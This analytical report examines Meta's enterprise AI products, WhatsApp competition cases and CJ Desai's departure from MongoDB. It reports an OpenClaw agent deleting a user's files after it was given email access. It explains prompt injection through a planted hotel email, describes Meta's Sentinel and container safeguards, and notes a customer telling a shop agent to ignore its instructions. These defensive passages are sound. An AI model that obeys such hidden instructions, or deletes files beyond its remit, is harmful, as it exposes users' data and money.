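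Willison is probably right that Meta would be unwise to train secretly on Standard customers' code, because the damages and lost business could easily outweigh the value of the extra data. The critics have a stronger case when they worry about changes in the small print. Kira reports that Meta gave developers $20 in free credits in July and later added a condition that it could use content sent with those credits to improve its products. Together with the default setting in the subscriptions, this suggests that a company is more likely to lose control of its code because it overlooked the terms than because Meta lied.

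### What a company can check

The terms on training are fairly clear for Standard customers, except about what "Usage Data" covers. ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Usage Data to improve API* records that, in the terms of early October, Meta reserves the right to use this data to develop and improve the API. A buyer should ask Meta exactly what the term includes. Subscribers also need to read separate subscription terms.

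A company can store code without training on it. ConductAtlas (2026) found that Meta could keep content to comply with the law or exercise its rights under the agreement, and that in May Meta also began allowing itself to keep content when its systems flagged a possible violation of its policies. That change came before Muse Code existed, so a buyer should check the current wording.

At launch, Meta let customers ask its sales team for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store the customer's content. Amplifying lists whether the option is available for Muse Code as unknown. Meta had earlier promised encryption and no use of customer content for advertising on the Llama API, but those commitments do not clearly extend to Muse Code.

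Administrator control is the weakest area. Amplifying could not establish whether Muse Code supports single sign-on, which lets a company manage employee access centrally, and found no published compliance certificates. The published terms also don't describe a way for an administrator to switch off Contributor mode for all employees at once. Until Meta confirms in writing that such a control exists, a company can reduce the risk by giving its engineers Standard API keys and forbidding the use of personal subscriptions for work.

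A company can use the log on each engineer's computer to help check what the agent did, but not what happens to the code on Meta's servers. For assurance about that, it has to rely on the contract or avoid sending Meta the code. Since October, Meta's terms have stated that it does not receive customers' content when they use its models through an authorised cloud provider. A company could also run Muse Spark Open on its own machines. In either case, it would first need to confirm that Muse Code works with that setup, or plan to use another coding tool.

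## The Muse agent: from personal assistant to company tool

The Muse agent can work in its user's email, calendar, shopping accounts and wallet, so its mistakes can affect clients and suppliers. Muse Code, by contrast, can normally change files in only one project. When Meta launched the Muse agent in September, the company explained in detail how the agent protects one person, but not how an employer would manage hundreds of these agents.

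### How Muse books a trip

Suppose the owner of the small design studio wants a return flight to a trade fair in Chicago for under $400. She first connects her accounts. She can let Muse read her email, or both read and send it. Her passwords go into secure storage, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them. Meta worked with outside services to build the first connections, and Muse can write its own connections to other services that have an API, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

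She then sends her request as an ordinary message in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse might find the fair's dates in an old email, check her calendar for clashes and divide the search among several subagents. It keeps working after she closes the app. She can watch its browser as it fills out the airline's form.

Everything Muse sends to the internet passes through Sentinel, a separate agent on the same virtual machine, which allows the action, blocks it or asks the owner. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a permission can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, an owner could let Muse search airline sites all week but still approve each purchase personally. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask about every small step, because people who see too many requests start approving them by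 reflex.

Once she approves the flight, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method she has saved there. Stripe says that elsewhere Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. A thief who later stole the card number from the airline could not use it. The card does not protect her if she approves a flight on the wrong day. The purchase protections that Meta lists, such as cover for damaged or lost items and free returns, seem to be meant for goods.

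Afterwards, she can see a record of what Muse has done and what it still plans to do.

Some businesses don't want agents as customers. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. A firm that let Muse book client dinners through Resy could lose its account.

### The human callers

On 16 September Meta expanded a trial in which Muse could phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut or ask whether a shop had an item in stock. That same week, Meta gave half of its employees a version that could pass the request to a human contractor, who made the call. KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal posts, made the test public on 22 September.

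Meta wanted more of the calls to succeed. A vice president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said the rate for AI callers was lower but gave no figure. One employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. A better model may not solve that problem, so Meta could need human callers for some time.

Many of the employees' objections were about privacy. One employee wrote that a tester had learned only after the call that a person had made it, and was worried about the information they had shared (Koebler, 2026, *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*). Meta had assured staff that the contractors had a lot of training in keeping data safe, but an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another employee found in a transcript that the contractor negotiating his internet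 bill had made a racist reference.

The vice president apologised for that call, conceded that "it was a miss" to start without proper disclosures, and said Meta had rolled the feature back. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and had proper disclosures.

These posts concern a test on Meta's own employees, so they are not evidence that contractors made calls for the public. But a buyer who hears that Muse completes 97% of its calls should ask how many of those calls people made. About a decade ago, Meta tested an assistant called M in Messenger, and media reports later estimated that people carried out around 70% of its tasks.

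Human callers would also make Muse much more expensive to run. If a contractor costs $12 an hour and a call takes 15 minutes, including time on hold, each call costs $3. Seven calls a month would then cost Meta more than the $20 it charges for the cheaper of its two Muse subscriptions. Meta would have to pay the full cost of calls made for users on the free plan.

The privacy problem is bigger for a company than for an individual because the information often belongs to someone else. A law firm that asked Muse to move a client's medical appointment could be giving the client's name and health details to a call centre. Before allowing that, the firm would need to know who employs the callers and how long they keep the transcripts.

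### Ten million users, but how many at work?

Zuckerberg said on Meta's 21 October earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within six weeks of its launch, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day (Estrada, 2026, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*). These figures imply roughly 2.5 million daily users. A month earlier, the research company Sensor Tower had counted just over 2.5 million total downloads, so Muse grew quickly, although downloads and completed set-ups are different measures.

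Like Muse's place in the download charts, these figures are weak evidence of demand from businesses. They don't separate work use from personal use, or paying subscribers from free users. They also don't measure how much work Muse does. Someone who asks it for a recipe presumably counts as a daily user, just like someone who has it book all of a company's travel.

Popularity with consumers can still help Meta sell to companies. Employees who like Muse at home may ask for it at work, and the owner of a small firm may start using a personal account for the business. In a large company, though, employees who like Muse rarely have the authority to approve it.

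Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, was cautious on the same call. She said the business opportunity would "develop over multiple years" and that Meta would increase its investment in line with "demonstrated customer demand". The number of companies that pay for Muse for their staff, and the number that renew, would be better evidence of that demand.

Muse has no company price, so the only guide to what it would cost an employer is the individual price of $20 or $100 a month. At $20, the 5,000-employee firm from the earlier example would pay $100,000 a month, but an employer would expect that to include management tools as well as personal accounts.

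### What an employer needs

In October 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

Companies already treat people this way. Even a completely honest bookkeeper could mistype an amount or fall for a forged invoice, so the firm requires a second signature on large payments. Likewise, a company can limit what an agent can do without first settling how far it can trust the model.

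Nadella has a commercial interest in this argument, since Microsoft sells tools for managing agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents containment, identity and manageability as basic features of Windows. But other developers also favour controls outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes protections for the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness and the tools in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

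The table compares five things an employer needs with what Meta described when it launched Muse and announced the platform.

| What a company needs | What Muse offered individuals at launch | What Meta said about employers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff identities: accounts the company can open and close, and a way to tell an employee's actions from the agent's | A personal account | Nothing |
| Limited permissions | Shipped: read or write access, with limits by service, task, transaction or time | Nothing about rules an employer could set |
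| Audit records | Shipped: a full record for the user | Nothing about access for the employer |
| Data separation | Shipped: a separate virtual machine for each user. Promised for late 2026: encryption with a key only the user holds | Nothing about keeping work and private data apart |
| A way to stop a task | Shipped: the user can refuse an approval or disconnect a service | Nothing about a stop control for administrators |

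Muse therefore has versions of most of these controls, but they belong to the user. If a claims handler at the insurer resigns, the insurer has to end her agent's access to its systems the same day. Without an administrator's control in Muse, it would have to close her mailbox and change her passwords. It could also block Muse from connecting to its email system, but that might not be enough, because Muse has a browser and can use passwords that an employee types into it.

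Stopping a task is urgent because agents work fast. Summer Yue, the contact named on Meta's safety report for Muse Spark, posted that an agent from OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. That agent was a different product from Muse, and she had only one to deal with. If a hostile email reached the agents of 500 employees, the insurer could not wait for each employee to notice and disconnect their accounts.

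Meta knows what large customers ask for, since WhatsApp Business advertises "enterprise-grade controls, guardrails and measurement" for the Meta Business Agent Platform. Those controls apply to agents that answer a company's customers, not to Muse.

### Are security and privacy built in?

Meta said it built Muse "from the ground up" to be safe, secure and private. Its published design supports much of the security claim. The main danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For instance, a fake hotel confirmation could contain an instruction to forward the studio owner's invoices to a stranger.

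According to Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, the company designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Muse and the files it works on are in a container, a closed-off part of the virtual machine. An attacker who gained full administrator rights inside the container would not have those rights on the rest of the machine. Outside the container, separate models check what passes between Muse and its language model for signs of prompt injection. Sentinel then checks what Muse tries to send. The hidden line in the hotel email might fool Muse, but Muse would still need permission to send the message with the invoices.

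Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) that the first Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. Sheasha says Meta trained the model behind Muse to be aware of such attacks, so the current version may resist them better.

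Muse is also hard to reconcile with the Agents Rule of Two, Meta's own guidance for agent developers. As Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* summarizes it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. Booking the flight involves all three, because Muse reads websites that strangers control, can access the owner's email and buys a ticket.

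A common safeguard is to have a person approve risky steps, and Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. This protects the owner only if she reads the request carefully and Sentinel correctly identifies which steps are routine enough to go ahead without her.

Meta says it does not share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems, but it can use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out. Some data also leaves the virtual machine so that the language model can process it, and Meta collects technical data about how Muse is running. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's policy forbids staff from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but that they technically could.

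Meta has promised to remove that possibility with Muse Confidential VM, a virtual machine it planned to release by the end of 2026. It would run in a *trusted execution environment*, hardware designed to keep even its operator from reading the data inside. WIRED reported that Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is involved in the work, and that Meta plans to let security firms inspect the source code.

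Such hardware can still fail if the software around it has flaws. The security company Trail of Bits audited a related Meta system that uses the same kind of hardware to process WhatsApp messages with AI. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta patched. These findings are a good reason for companies to wait for a similar audit of Confidential VM.

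Confidential VM could also create a problem for employers, because if only the employee holds the key, the company can't read the agent's records during a fraud investigation or after the employee leaves. A business version would probably need a key that the employer controls, and employees would have to accept that their employer could read what they told Muse.

### Independent safety tests

No one outside Meta appears to have published a safety test of the complete Muse agent. The nearest evidence is about its underlying model, Muse Spark. daily.dev's *Introducing Muse Spark* mentions that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the model for its April launch. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta's own scientists also tested it with PropensityBench, which simulates complex, high-stakes situations.

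PropensityBench is only partly independent evidence. Researchers at the university developed it with Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang ran before he joined Meta, and Meta carried out the test itself. Both assessments also came months before Meta released the agent, and a test of the model alone can't show whether Sentinel would stop the invoices from going out.

In a small trial of its own, a company could give Muse a mailbox with invented clients and a payment card with a low limit, send it emails that contain hidden instructions, and count how often Muse follows them and how often Sentinel catches the resulting actions.

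## Meta Business Agent: automated customer conversations

Unlike Muse, which acts for the account's owner, Meta Business Agent answers customers on behalf of a business, so its mistakes affect people who never chose to use it.

### From pilots to a paid product

Meta tested AI agents for customer support in WhatsApp for nearly two years before launching them globally on 3 June 2026, according to TechWyse's *Meta Launches Business Agent Globally*. The investor news feed Rallies' *Meta Launches Global AI Business Agent with 1M Pilots and Enterprise Pricing* names India, Mexico and Brazil as the pilot countries. The agents already worked in WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta added Instagram in June.

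The global launch was spread over more than one day. India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) dates the Indian launch to 8 July, even though India had been a pilot country.

Meta sells two rather different products under the same name:

- **The app version** is for small businesses that use the free WhatsApp Business app. An owner can set it up on a phone.
- **The platform version**, which Meta opened on 1 July, is for companies that connect their own software to WhatsApp through its API.

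The app version has fewer features. It can't take payments or pass a conversation to a particular member of staff, according to Wati, which sells competing software.

The platform version has stricter eligibility rules. In its developer documentation, Meta (2026) limits it to businesses in authorised countries and excludes finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services. The hair salon in the earlier example could use it, but the insurer almost certainly could not.

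### One customer, from question to order

Take a clothes shop in Brazil that uses the platform version. Before the agent can answer anyone, the shop has to supply three things:

- **Knowledge:** opening hours, common questions, web pages, and files such as the returns policy.
- **Behaviour:** the tone to use and the rules to follow. Jelou's *Configuration*, a guide from a company that helps businesses set up the agent, gives a limit of 20,000 characters. It recommends explicit rules about what the agent should do, what it should not do and when it should ask for help.
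- **Actions:** connections to the shop's own systems, so that the agent can check stock or look up an order. Meta offers connections to hundreds of systems, including the customer-service software Zendesk.

The shop can then test the agent with a short list of approved phone numbers, and needs to give Meta a payment method only when it opens the agent to everyone.

Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives a sample conversation in which a shop reminds a customer about a shirt she left in her online basket, and she asks whether it comes in a small. Her message opens a 24-hour window in which the shop can reply freely, and each new message from her restarts the 24 hours.

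The agent answers the customer, and if the shop has connected its stock system, the agent can check how many small shirts are in stock instead of relying on an old file. The customer asks whether the shirt also comes in white, and the agent answers again. Then she writes that she is ready to pay but her card has expired.

The agent then hands the chat to an employee, who replies through the shop's own software. The employee helps the customer pay, and the shop sends an order confirmation. At a hair salon, the agent could instead end the conversation by booking an appointment through the salon's calendar.

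### Where conversations can go wrong

Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for the agent. But the way it works makes four kinds of failure likely.

If a shop uploads a price list in May and raises its prices in June, the agent may keep quoting the old ones. The shop can reduce this risk by having the agent look up each price in the live catalogue and having the checkout software calculate the total.

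If a shop's returns policy doesn't mention sale items, the model may invent a plausible rule, and the business can be liable for that answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Wati reports that Meta's agent replies only when it is confident enough in its answer and otherwise flags the chat for the owner. That helps when the model's confidence is low, but language models can also be confident in wrong answers.

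A customer could try to manipulate the agent by claiming that the manager had promised her 80% off, or by telling it to ignore its instructions. If she is persistent, she may get the agent to break a written rule against discounts. It is safer for the shop to set up its own systems to reject any discount above 10%, whatever the agent requests.

Some failed handovers come from unfinished software. 360dialog, a company that connects businesses to WhatsApp, warns in its guide *Meta Business Agent* that Meta is still working out billing and parts of how the agent handles handovers and files. Other handovers fail because the shop is closed. If a customer asks for a person at six on Saturday evening and the shop reopens at nine on Monday, 39 hours have passed and the reply window has closed. The employee can then contact her only with a template message, the format WhatsApp requires when a business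 starts a conversation. A shop that closes at weekends should at least have the agent tell customers when someone will reply.

### What a small shop would pay

Meta has charged for the platform version since 1 August. The price worldwide is $2 per million tokens, which covers the AI and message delivery. Cached tokens are free. Meta estimates that a typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens and so costs 4 to 5 cents. Most of those tokens are presumably the shop's instructions and information, not the answer.

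Suppose the clothes shop has 600 conversations a month, or about 20 a day. Three quarters are simple questions that take four replies, and the rest are longer exchanges that take ten. Employees send 150 messages after handovers, and the shop sends 200 order confirmations. With Meta's token estimates and its delivery rate for Brazil in July, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Quantity | Rate | Monthly cost |
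|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 450 × 80,000 tokens | $2 per million tokens | $72.00 |
| Longer exchanges | 150 × 250,000 tokens | $2 per million tokens | $75.00 |
| Employees' replies | 150 messages | First 1,000 a month free | $0.00 |
| Order confirmations | 200 messages | 0.68 cents each | $1.36 |
| **Total** | | | **$148.36** |

Meta would charge extra for reminders about abandoned baskets, at its rate for marketing messages. If the shop makes $15 on each order, the agent has to bring in about ten extra orders a month, or save about $150 a month in wages, to cover its cost.

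If employees sent all 3,450 replies, the business would pay $16.66 in delivery fees plus their wages. Ordinary replies to customers were free from November 2024 until 1 October, when Meta began charging for each one after the first 1,000 a month. The charge also applies when another company's AI writes the reply, so a business that uses a rival agent now pays both the AI provider and Meta.

Meta argues that its own agent is still the better deal. On its main price page, it compares its agent's cost of 4 to 5 cents with 9 to 10 cents for a complex agent from another company. But in a separate notice about the price changes, Meta (2026) estimates that a simpler outside agent costs 2 to 3 cents.

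Even that may be too high now that small models are so cheap. At the November price of Muse Ember, a reply with 22,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about a quarter of a cent, or just under one cent with delivery in Brazil. The shop would also have to pay someone to build and maintain the agent, which could easily cost more than the $148 it would pay Meta. A chain with a hundred shops has much more reason to compare the costs.

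A very small shop probably uses the app version, which can't yet calculate a bill. Meta plans to include the agent in some tiers of its WhatsApp Business Premium subscription, but Meta has not published what each tier includes, according to Omnichat, another seller of messaging software.

### How many businesses use it

Reuters reported that the one million businesses Meta cited in June were using earlier chatbots, and Meta's later wording supports this. In a July report on what it calls the agentic economy, Meta (2026) wrote that more than one million businesses used "AI-enabled chatbots" with customers each week. It described chatbots that answer common questions as the foundation for agents that take action.

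The figure also dates from before 1 August, when Meta began charging for the platform version, so it does not show how many businesses are willing to pay.

Meta counts more than one billion active conversations with businesses every day across its three apps. This is the market Meta hopes to reach, since people or simple bots may handle most of those conversations.

None of these figures measure sales. Meta's launch post for WhatsApp promises that businesses can "10X or 100X" their output but gives no method to support the claim. A shop would have to test the agent's effect on sales itself, for example by turning it on in alternate weeks and comparing completed orders, returns and complaints. Meta gives businesses data on the agent's messages, tokens and charges, so the shop could compare the charges with any extra profit.

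### Why this product depends most on Meta's reach

A shop's customers don't have to change anything to use Meta Business Agent, because they already message the shop on WhatsApp and the agent replies in the same chat. To sell Muse Code, by contrast, Meta has to persuade engineers to give up a tool they already use. A shop that uses the agent keeps its phone number, and its catalogue is often already on WhatsApp. Meta is also making businesses that use the agent easier to find with WhatsApp's search bar.

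This gives Meta an advantage over a rival whose agent is just as good. It also means Meta competes with other AI companies on a service whose prices and rules it sets, which is why competition authorities have become involved.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

The dispute concerns general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which people could message on WhatsApp like any other contact. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp's business API. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the terms barred AI providers when AI was the main service they offered. A shop could still use another company's AI to answer its customers.

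The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* lists Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two smaller companies, Luzia and Zapia, among the providers affected.

Meta's main defence was that it had not designed the API for chatbots and that they put extra strain on its systems, according to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil*. It also argued that AI companies could reach users without WhatsApp. The technical argument became weaker in March, when Meta agreed to carry the same traffic for a fee. A fee could pay for more servers, so the strain justified charging rivals but not excluding them.

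#### Italy

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating the prominence of Meta AI in WhatsApp since July 2025, and it added the new terms to the case in November. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025).

The Italian authority dropped its case on 8 June 2026 without clearing Meta. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, had extended its own investigation to Italy in April. This ended the Italian authority's jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026).

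#### Brazil

Luzia and Zapia took their complaint to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, which suspended the new terms in January 2026. Its tribunal unanimously upheld that decision on 4 March. According to a CADE document, a federal court in Brasília also rejected Meta's challenge, finding that the ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly within WhatsApp.

According to Blockport, Meta then let the chatbots back in but charged their providers $0.0625 per message from 11 March. A user who received ten replies a day would cost the provider $18.75 a month, which is nearly the price of Meta's cheaper Muse subscription and hardly affordable for a provider whose chatbot is free.

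In April, CADE ruled that the charge broke its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta had argued that the order prohibited only exclusion, and that its price was reasonable and in line with other platforms' prices.

#### The European Union

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025. Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered rivals paid access in March and a free month in May, but neither offer settled the matter.

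On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission found that Meta had, "at first sight", abused a dominant position, and that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

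This interim order protects competitors during the investigation. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. Such orders are rare, and the previous one was in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued that the market could tip towards Meta before a normal investigation ended. The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

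Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That complaint has gained some force since October, because a European bakery now pays for its replies after the first 1,000 a month, while the order entitles ChatGPT to send them for free. But Meta itself introduced the bakery's charge nearly four months after the order, and the bakery does not compete with Meta AI.

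Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can suspend one on request. The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* cites a precedent, IMS Health, in which the court suspended an earlier interim order.

The Commission has since published its full decision, which rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain, the fee and rivals' need for WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation is still open and has no deadline. Türkiye has opened its own investigation into Meta's use of AI in WhatsApp, as PYMNTS noted.

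For now, these cases change little for a shop choosing a customer-service agent. The EU order covers general-purpose assistants, so a shop that uses another company's agent to answer its customers still has to pay Meta's new delivery charges.

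## CJ Desai's appointment and its effect on MongoDB

Meta launched its four enterprise products one at a time over about three months, and CJ Desai now has to sell them as one business. His post, chief enterprise platform officer, is new, according to *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The first goal is to get more companies and developers to use Muse, according to *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business* (Deutscher, 2026). That is an ambitious start, because Muse is the product Meta has adapted least for employers. Making the Muse agent something companies can deploy would mean adding the administrator controls that employers need.

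Desai's direct access to Zuckerberg could help him here. The engineers who would build those controls may work for another executive with other priorities, and Desai can ask Zuckerberg to settle a disagreement over priorities.

### What Meta has not said about the job

Meta said Desai "will join" the company but gave no start date. He resigned from MongoDB on the day of the announcement, so he may have started soon afterwards. Press coverage of the appointment doesn't mention his pay. US rules require listed companies to publish the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three best-paid other executive officers, so Meta's 2027 shareholder documents could include his pay if he is among them.

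It is also unclear who works for Desai, and whether Naomi Gleit, who leads the Enterprise Solutions team, now reports to him. Gleit had told her team to develop "repeatable playbooks and tooling", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI*. That means engineers should be able to reuse one customer's solution for the next. PYMNTS called the phrase the usual language of a company that hasn't yet tested its service model.

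Meta does not appear to have announced any senior hires or a reorganisation under Desai since September, and he seems to have made no major public statement about the business since the launch.

### Which launch-day statements are his

Press reports disagree about who made some of the launch-day statements, partly because Desai and Zuckerberg made similar points. According to Dina, the phrase "next major pillar" comes from Zuckerberg's post on X, while Desai wrote on LinkedIn that Meta "has a rare advantage in this transition", citing almost the same strengths that Zuckerberg had listed.

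The sentence about turning Meta's "AI stack into products and services" is harder to attribute. Deutscher quotes it as Desai's, and Wallstreetcn also credited it to him, but Reuters used nearly the same words as its own description of his job. It refers to Meta Enterprise Platform and "its AI stack", which sounds more like a company announcement than an executive talking about his own plans. The next sentence in Deutscher's quotation, a promise that security and privacy are built into the enterprise products "from the outset", has the same tone. Both probably come from Meta's announcement, so they are better evidence of Meta's official position than of Desai's thinking.

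### From Oracle to MongoDB

Desai has worked in business software for more than 25 years. The table draws on his biography in MongoDB's announcement of his appointment (2025), Whiting's *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta* (2026), and PYMNTS's *MongoDB Names Cloudflare Executive CJ Desai as President and CEO*.

| Period | Company and what it sells | Desai's role |
|---|---|---|
| Start of his career | Oracle: databases and business software | Member of the team that launched its first cloud service |
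| Before ServiceNow | Symantec (security software) and EMC (data storage) | Executive posts |
| Nearly eight years, to 2024 | ServiceNow: software for running a company's internal processes | President and chief operating officer in 2023 and 2024 |
| Just over a year, to 7 November 2025 | Cloudflare: network and security services for websites and apps | President of product and engineering |
| 10 November 2025 to 28 September 2026 | MongoDB: databases for software developers | President and chief executive |

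He led MongoDB for 322 days, or about ten and a half months, which most reports round up to 11.

When MongoDB appointed Desai, Constellation Research's *MongoDB names CJ Desai CEO* noted that he had left ServiceNow after violating company policy. After an internal complaint, ServiceNow had investigated its recruitment of the US Army's chief information officer to run its public-sector business. It found that the hiring had broken company rules and agreed with Desai that he would resign.

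The episode was public before Cloudflare and MongoDB hired Desai. Tom Killalea, MongoDB's chairman, said in 2025 that Desai had the board's unanimous support. The episode could still come up if Meta tries to sell the platform to government agencies, which often have strict rules about suppliers that recruit their officials.

### The experience that matters most at Meta

Desai's job at ServiceNow is the most relevant of his previous jobs. ServiceNow's customers are mainly large organisations that use its software for tasks such as handling employees' requests for a new laptop or access to a system. They expect to control who can do what and to have records of what was done, and they would expect the same of Muse.

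ServiceNow also grew very fast while Desai was there. In its announcement, MongoDB credited him with helping to increase ServiceNow's annualised revenue from $1.5 billion to over $10 billion without relying on acquisitions, which is growth of about 27% a year over eight years. But MongoDB gave these figures while introducing its new chief executive to investors. Desai was also one of several senior executives at ServiceNow, and the total doesn't show how much of the growth was due to him.

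His time at Cloudflare and MongoDB is more relevant to Muse API. Both companies sell to developers, who often try a service on a small project before their employer signs a large contract. Much of MongoDB's revenue depends on how much customers use its cloud database, just as Meta's API revenue depends on how many tokens its customers use.

Desai also changed MongoDB's sales leadership. The company appointed Erica Volini as chief customer officer and then Ryan Mac Ban as chief revenue officer, according to MongoDB (2026). Mac Ban started on 27 April and led the global sales team for five months before Desai left. That is too short to judge whether the changes worked, since a large company can take longer than that to agree on one software contract.

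Desai's record is less helpful for judging how he would sell Meta Business Agent to a hair salon. Cloudflare and MongoDB let small customers sign up online, but those customers are usually developers or people who run websites, while a salon owner wants an agent that works without a developer or someone to run a website.

### MongoDB brings back its former chief executive

MongoDB's handover to Desai had been orderly. Cloudflare announced on 30 October 2025 that he would leave a week later, and on 3 November MongoDB named him to succeed Dev Ittycheria after what it called a comprehensive search. Ittycheria retired from full-time work but stayed on the board and agreed to advise Desai.

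Desai's departure was much more abrupt. On 28 September 2026, MongoDB appointed Ittycheria interim president and chief executive with immediate effect, and said it had hired an executive search firm to help find a permanent successor. In the statement Whiting quotes, Killalea said there was "no better person" for the interim role and that Ittycheria had remained an active board member. MongoDB also reaffirmed the financial forecasts it had issued on 1 September.

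When a chief executive leaves without warning, investors worry about losing the person and fear that the person knows something bad about the business. MongoDB addressed the second concern by repeating its forecasts in the statement that same morning.

Dev Ittycheria became MongoDB's chief executive on 3 September 2014, according to MongoDB (2014). He had previously co-founded the software company BladeLogic, taken it public and sold it for about $900 million. During his 11 years at MongoDB, annual revenue grew from $35 million to $2.3 billion, according to The Stack's *MongoDB CEO Dev Ittycheria resigns after a rip roaring 11 year run*. The number of customers rose from 4,300 when the company went public in 2017 to more than 59,900.

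MongoDB had still not found a permanent successor more than nine weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Stock Falls 12% Premarket Despite Earnings Beat and Higher Forecast* (2 December 2026). Ittycheria knows the company well enough to run it in the meantime, but he had already chosen to retire once.

### How far the shares fell

Meta published its announcement at 8:36 a.m. New York time, almost an hour before the stock market opened. News outlets then reported different falls in MongoDB's share price: 18%, 21% and 27%. These can all be right because the outlets took the figures at different times that day.

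Whiting reported that the shares fell about $85 to around $325, so they had closed at roughly $410 on the previous trading day. The other prices in the table are calculated from that figure.

| Point in the day on 28 September | Fall from the previous close | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 a.m., reported by Whiting | About 21% | $325 |
| Morning trading, reported by Reuters | 18% | $336 |
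| Lowest point, reported by Business Insider | 27% | $299 |
| Just after the market closed, reported by Deutscher | More than 18% | Just under $336 |

MongoDB's shares closed down just over 18%, which is the best single measure of the day's fall. The 27% figure, which Dina took from Business Insider, is the fall at the day's lowest point, and the shares had recovered about a third of that loss by the close.

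Even so, an 18% fall in MongoDB's share price is large for the loss of one executive. The company's latest quarterly profit was $61 million, or 74 cents a share, which implies about 82 million shares. The fall of $74 a share therefore cut its market value by around $6 billion.

The timing probably made investors more nervous. Software shares had fallen earlier in the year on fears that AI tools would replace ordinary business software, and some shareholders may have taken it as a bad sign that the head of a software company was leaving for an AI business after less than a year.

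### Was the reaction overdone?

The brokerage Piper Sandler called Desai's departure "disappointing" in a note that Reuters quoted on the day, but said that MongoDB was still well placed strategically and that the share-price reaction was "overdone".

The shares recovered a little at first, closing at $348.69 on 19 October, according to Insider Monkey's *Can MongoDB (MDB) Hold Its Guidance After Losing Its Chief Executive?*. That was about 4% above the closing price on the day Desai left, but 15% below the price before the news. Insider Monkey also calculated that the shares had returned 32% over the previous six months, so they must have risen by more than half between April and late September. Some of that rise may have reflected confidence in Desai.

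MongoDB's next results, on 1 December, supported Piper Sandler's view of the business. Revenue for the three months to 31 October was $781.7 million, while analysts had expected $762 million. EconoTimes reports that MongoDB also raised its full-year revenue forecast from $2.99–3.03 billion to $3.055–3.06 billion. It is therefore unlikely that Desai left because he expected sales to collapse.

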